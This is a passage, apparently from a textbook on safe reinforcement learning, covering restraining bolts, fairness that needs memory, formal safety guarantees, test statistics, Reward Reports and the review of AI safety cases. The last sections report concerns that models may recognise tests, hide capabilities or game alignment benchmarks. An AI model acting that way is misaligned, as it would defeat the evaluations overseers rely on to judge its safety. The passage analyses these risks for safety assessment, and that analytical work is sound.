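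The bolt's owner writes rules in temporal logic, and software turns each rule into an automaton much like a reward machine. At every step, the bolt gives the agent the automaton's current state as an extra input, and adds a reward when the agent satisfies the rule. The agent's learning algorithm and other inputs stay the same.

In one test, a simulated robot served two guests at a party. Its inputs were its own position and the locations of people, drinks and snacks. Without the bolt, it would have learned to take one item to any guest by the shortest path. The bolt also had access to each guest's identity, age and what they had received, and it required the robot to serve everyone exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. The robot learned the task in about a minute of simulation. In the video game Breakout, the same bolt made two agents with different abilities clear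 the bricks from left to right.

The bolt changes the robot's reward but does not block any action. Suppose a guest asks for wine, a delivery earns a reward of 1, and the bolt adds 2 if no minor has received alcohol. A robot that knows the guest is a minor will refuse, because it would lose 2 to gain 1. If the designers later raise the delivery reward to 3, the robot will serve the wine.

De Giacomo and colleagues require the robot's state and the automaton's state to form a Markov state together, as with a reward machine. At the simulated party, people sat in known places, so the robot could learn which seat belonged to a minor. If guests move around, the robot can't tell who is a minor. When 30% of them are, serving wine earns an average of 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.4 and refusing earns 2, so the robot serves everyone. The bolt receives each guest's age but sends the robot only the stage of the rule.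 Its owner could fix this by sending the age group as well, or by letting the bolt stop the handover, which would make it a shield with memory.

### Fairness that needs memory

Fairness often depends on who received what earlier. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of splitting 80,000 vaccines between two countries over four months. One plan gives country A 20,000 in each of the first two months and country B 20,000 in each of the last two. The other gives each country 10,000 every month.

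Under both plans, each recipient ends with 40,000 vaccines. But under the first plan, A is ahead by 20,000 after the first month, 40,000 after the second and 20,000 after the third. If designers score fairness as minus the sum of the monthly gaps, the first plan scores −80,000 and the second scores 0.

Alamdari and colleagues separate the choices behind such a score. A status function describes how well each person has done, given the whole history. An aggregation function combines those statuses into a score. The designers also choose whether to check at the end, at regular intervals, at every step, or after particular events, such as each million vaccines.

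A robot needs memory to do well on these scores. If the coffee robot divides 100 deliveries between two floors by tossing a coin each time, one floor will on average get about eight more than the other. If it uses a single bit of memory to record which floor it served last, it can alternate, and the gap never exceeds one.

Alamdari and colleagues proved when a finite memory is enough to make the status Markov. The status must have a finite number of possible values, and a finite automaton must be able to recognise the histories that lead to each value. As with reward machines, the memory can hold a count up to some maximum but not an unlimited one.

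They also tested learning agents on a simulated shop that distributes doughnuts to five customers who come and go. The best agent kept a count for each customer and reused every experience with many different counts, much as CRM does with reward machine states. An agent with the same counts but no reuse did worse, so the right memory alone was not enough to learn well. The results were similar in a simulation of bank loans, where the agents had to keep loans to two groups equal while making a 10% profit.

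Counts that keep growing make learning slow on long tasks. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) therefore gives older allocations less weight. If a delivery's weight shrinks by 10% at each step, a running total of one delivery per step never exceeds 10, but a delivery from 50 steps ago counts only 0.5% as much as a new one. Designers have to decide whether people should forgive old unfairness that quickly.

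Alamdari and colleagues assume that the agent can observe the whole environment, but in the office, people the robot ignored may have stopped holding up their mugs. If the robot then serves nine out of ten raised mugs on each floor, its record looks fair because it leaves out the people who gave up.

### Proving safety from a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to extend formal guarantees to much more capable systems. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. The stairwell shield is a small example, with the braking rules as its model and "never enter the stairwell" as its specification.

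They argue that developers of systems above some level of risk or capability should have to show such guarantees, because society already demands high standards of critical infrastructure. They also think research could plausibly make this feasible while keeping the guaranteed systems competitive.

Sceptics object that no one will be able to write an adequate model or specification for systems that deal with people. The problems in earlier sections support this objection. Designers often do not know which variables are hidden, and they struggle to define even considerate driving. A proof also carries over every mistake in its model. Suppose a proof limits the chance of an accident to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that makes the true chance 10%. The overall chance is then about one in a thousand, and a stronger proof would hardly reduce it.

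Supporters can reply that the model needs to cover only what the specification mentions. A proof about the stairwell has to account for speeds and distances, but not for why people order coffee. The model can also allow for a range of possibilities, such as any floor from dry to wet, though the system must then act more cautiously. Engineers can compare the model's predictions with events as they happen and switch to a simple fallback when the two diverge. The tests for missing history can also show where the model is incomplete.

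These replies are convincing for narrow physical harms, especially when the machine can safely stop. They are weaker for an insulin controller, because stopping the insulin may injure the patient. They are weakest for a chatbot that can influence what its users want, because people disagree about which effects are acceptable. Better automated theorem provers help with the verifier, but the objection concerns the other two parts.

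### What a clean test record supports

Without a proof, a team has to rely on tests, and rare failures require a great many of them. If each episode fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 10,000, the team needs

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n ≈ 3/0.0001 = 30,000. At 60 deliveries a day, the coffee robot would need 500 working days without a failure. If it fails once, the requirement rises to about 47,000 episodes, and with two failures it rises to about 63,000.

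The calculation assumes independence. Suppose the 30,000 deliveries took place on 100 days, with 300 on each day across several robots. A wet floor or a faulty software update could affect all of a day's deliveries together. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent episodes as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of episodes per day and ρ is the correlation between failures on the same day. With ρ = 0.1, the 30,000 deliveries are worth about 970, which supports only a failure rate below roughly 1 in 320. Spreading the same number of deliveries over more days and buildings would give stronger evidence.

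Drift also weakens the result. Suppose 10% of next year's deliveries involve something that never occurred in the tests, such as a new type of cup, and the robot fails on 1% of them. Even if the old limit of 1 in 10,000 holds for the rest, the overall failure rate will be about 1 in 900. Retraining weakens the result too, because the tests were run on a policy that is no longer in use. Simulated episodes are easy to run in large numbers, but they measure only how often the policy fails in the simulator.

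### Records and monitoring

Conditions change, so someone has to know what the designers assumed and notice when those assumptions stop being true. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposes a document for this purpose, called a Reward Report. Developers already describe trained models in "model cards" and data in "datasheets". A Reward Report adds a description of what the system optimises and how feedback reaches it, so that regulators and other affected people can discuss those choices before deployment.

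*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Gilbert and colleagues, treats the report as a living document that developers update as the system and its surroundings change. For the coffee robot, some of the entries might be:

| Entry | Content | When to revise it |
|---|---|---|
| What the reward counts | Ordered cups delivered, minus 0.3 per cup made | People start ordering by phone |
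| What the robot remembers | Whether each desk has an open order | Desks move |
| What it cannot observe | Wet floors and people who have stopped asking | Spills cluster on rainy days |
| Limits outside the reward | One spill a day on average, and a shield at the stairwell | The robot gets new wheels or a heavier tray |
| Independent check | A monthly survey of whether people got their coffee | The survey and the reward disagree |

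The team needs to set its alarm thresholds in advance, or it will be tempted to explain away each bad week. If spills happen independently at an average of one per working day, ten or more in a five-day week will occur by chance about 3% of the time. An alarm set at ten spills a week would therefore go off falsely once or twice a year, which is acceptable for a coffee robot. A hospital might accept many more false alarms to catch a real change sooner.

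For some systems, the law requires parts of this record. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to document what the system optimises for, make it log events automatically and monitor it after sale. A learned insulin controller would normally count as high-risk because it is part of a medical device. An office coffee robot probably would not, unless its learned parts perform a safety function. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone these duties, so a team has to check which date applies to its product. A Reward Report would supply much of the required content, although the Act does not specifically require one.

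### Judging someone else's case

In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers of large language models, which they train partly with reinforcement learning, have begun to publish similar arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misaligned models on eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes.

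Anthropic concluded that the risk was low, up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating because of recent security incidents involving its models.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

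The reason a system is rated safe matters as much as the rating. An argument based on the model's limited ability no longer holds once the developer trains a stronger model, whereas one based on well-tested safeguards might still apply. Likewise, if the coffee robot is safe only because its motor is weak, the team has to make a new safety case when it fits a stronger motor.

A reviewer should also ask whether separate pieces of evidence could fail for the same reason. Anthropic supports its claim about unnoticed misalignment with four arguments, based on earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the training process and its alignment tests. If four such arguments each had a 20% chance of missing a problem, and failed independently, all four would miss it only 0.16% of the time. But if there were a 5% chance of a flaw that defeated all four, the chance of them all missing the problem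 would be at least 5%. Models' ability to recognise tests could be such a flaw, at least for the arguments that rest on observed behaviour.

Such reviews still lack agreed standards. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not yet make standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment benchmarks may mean only that the models learned to game them during training. Anthropic's numbered claims are a step towards claims an auditor can check, but phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" are hard to prove wrong.

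Outsiders also depend on what the developer lets them see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but did neither. METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how much AI speeds up the company's research. It could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore cannot check how METR weighed that evidence. A hospital that buys a learned insulin controller has more leverage, because it can make the purchase conditional on access to the logs and the right to publish what they show.
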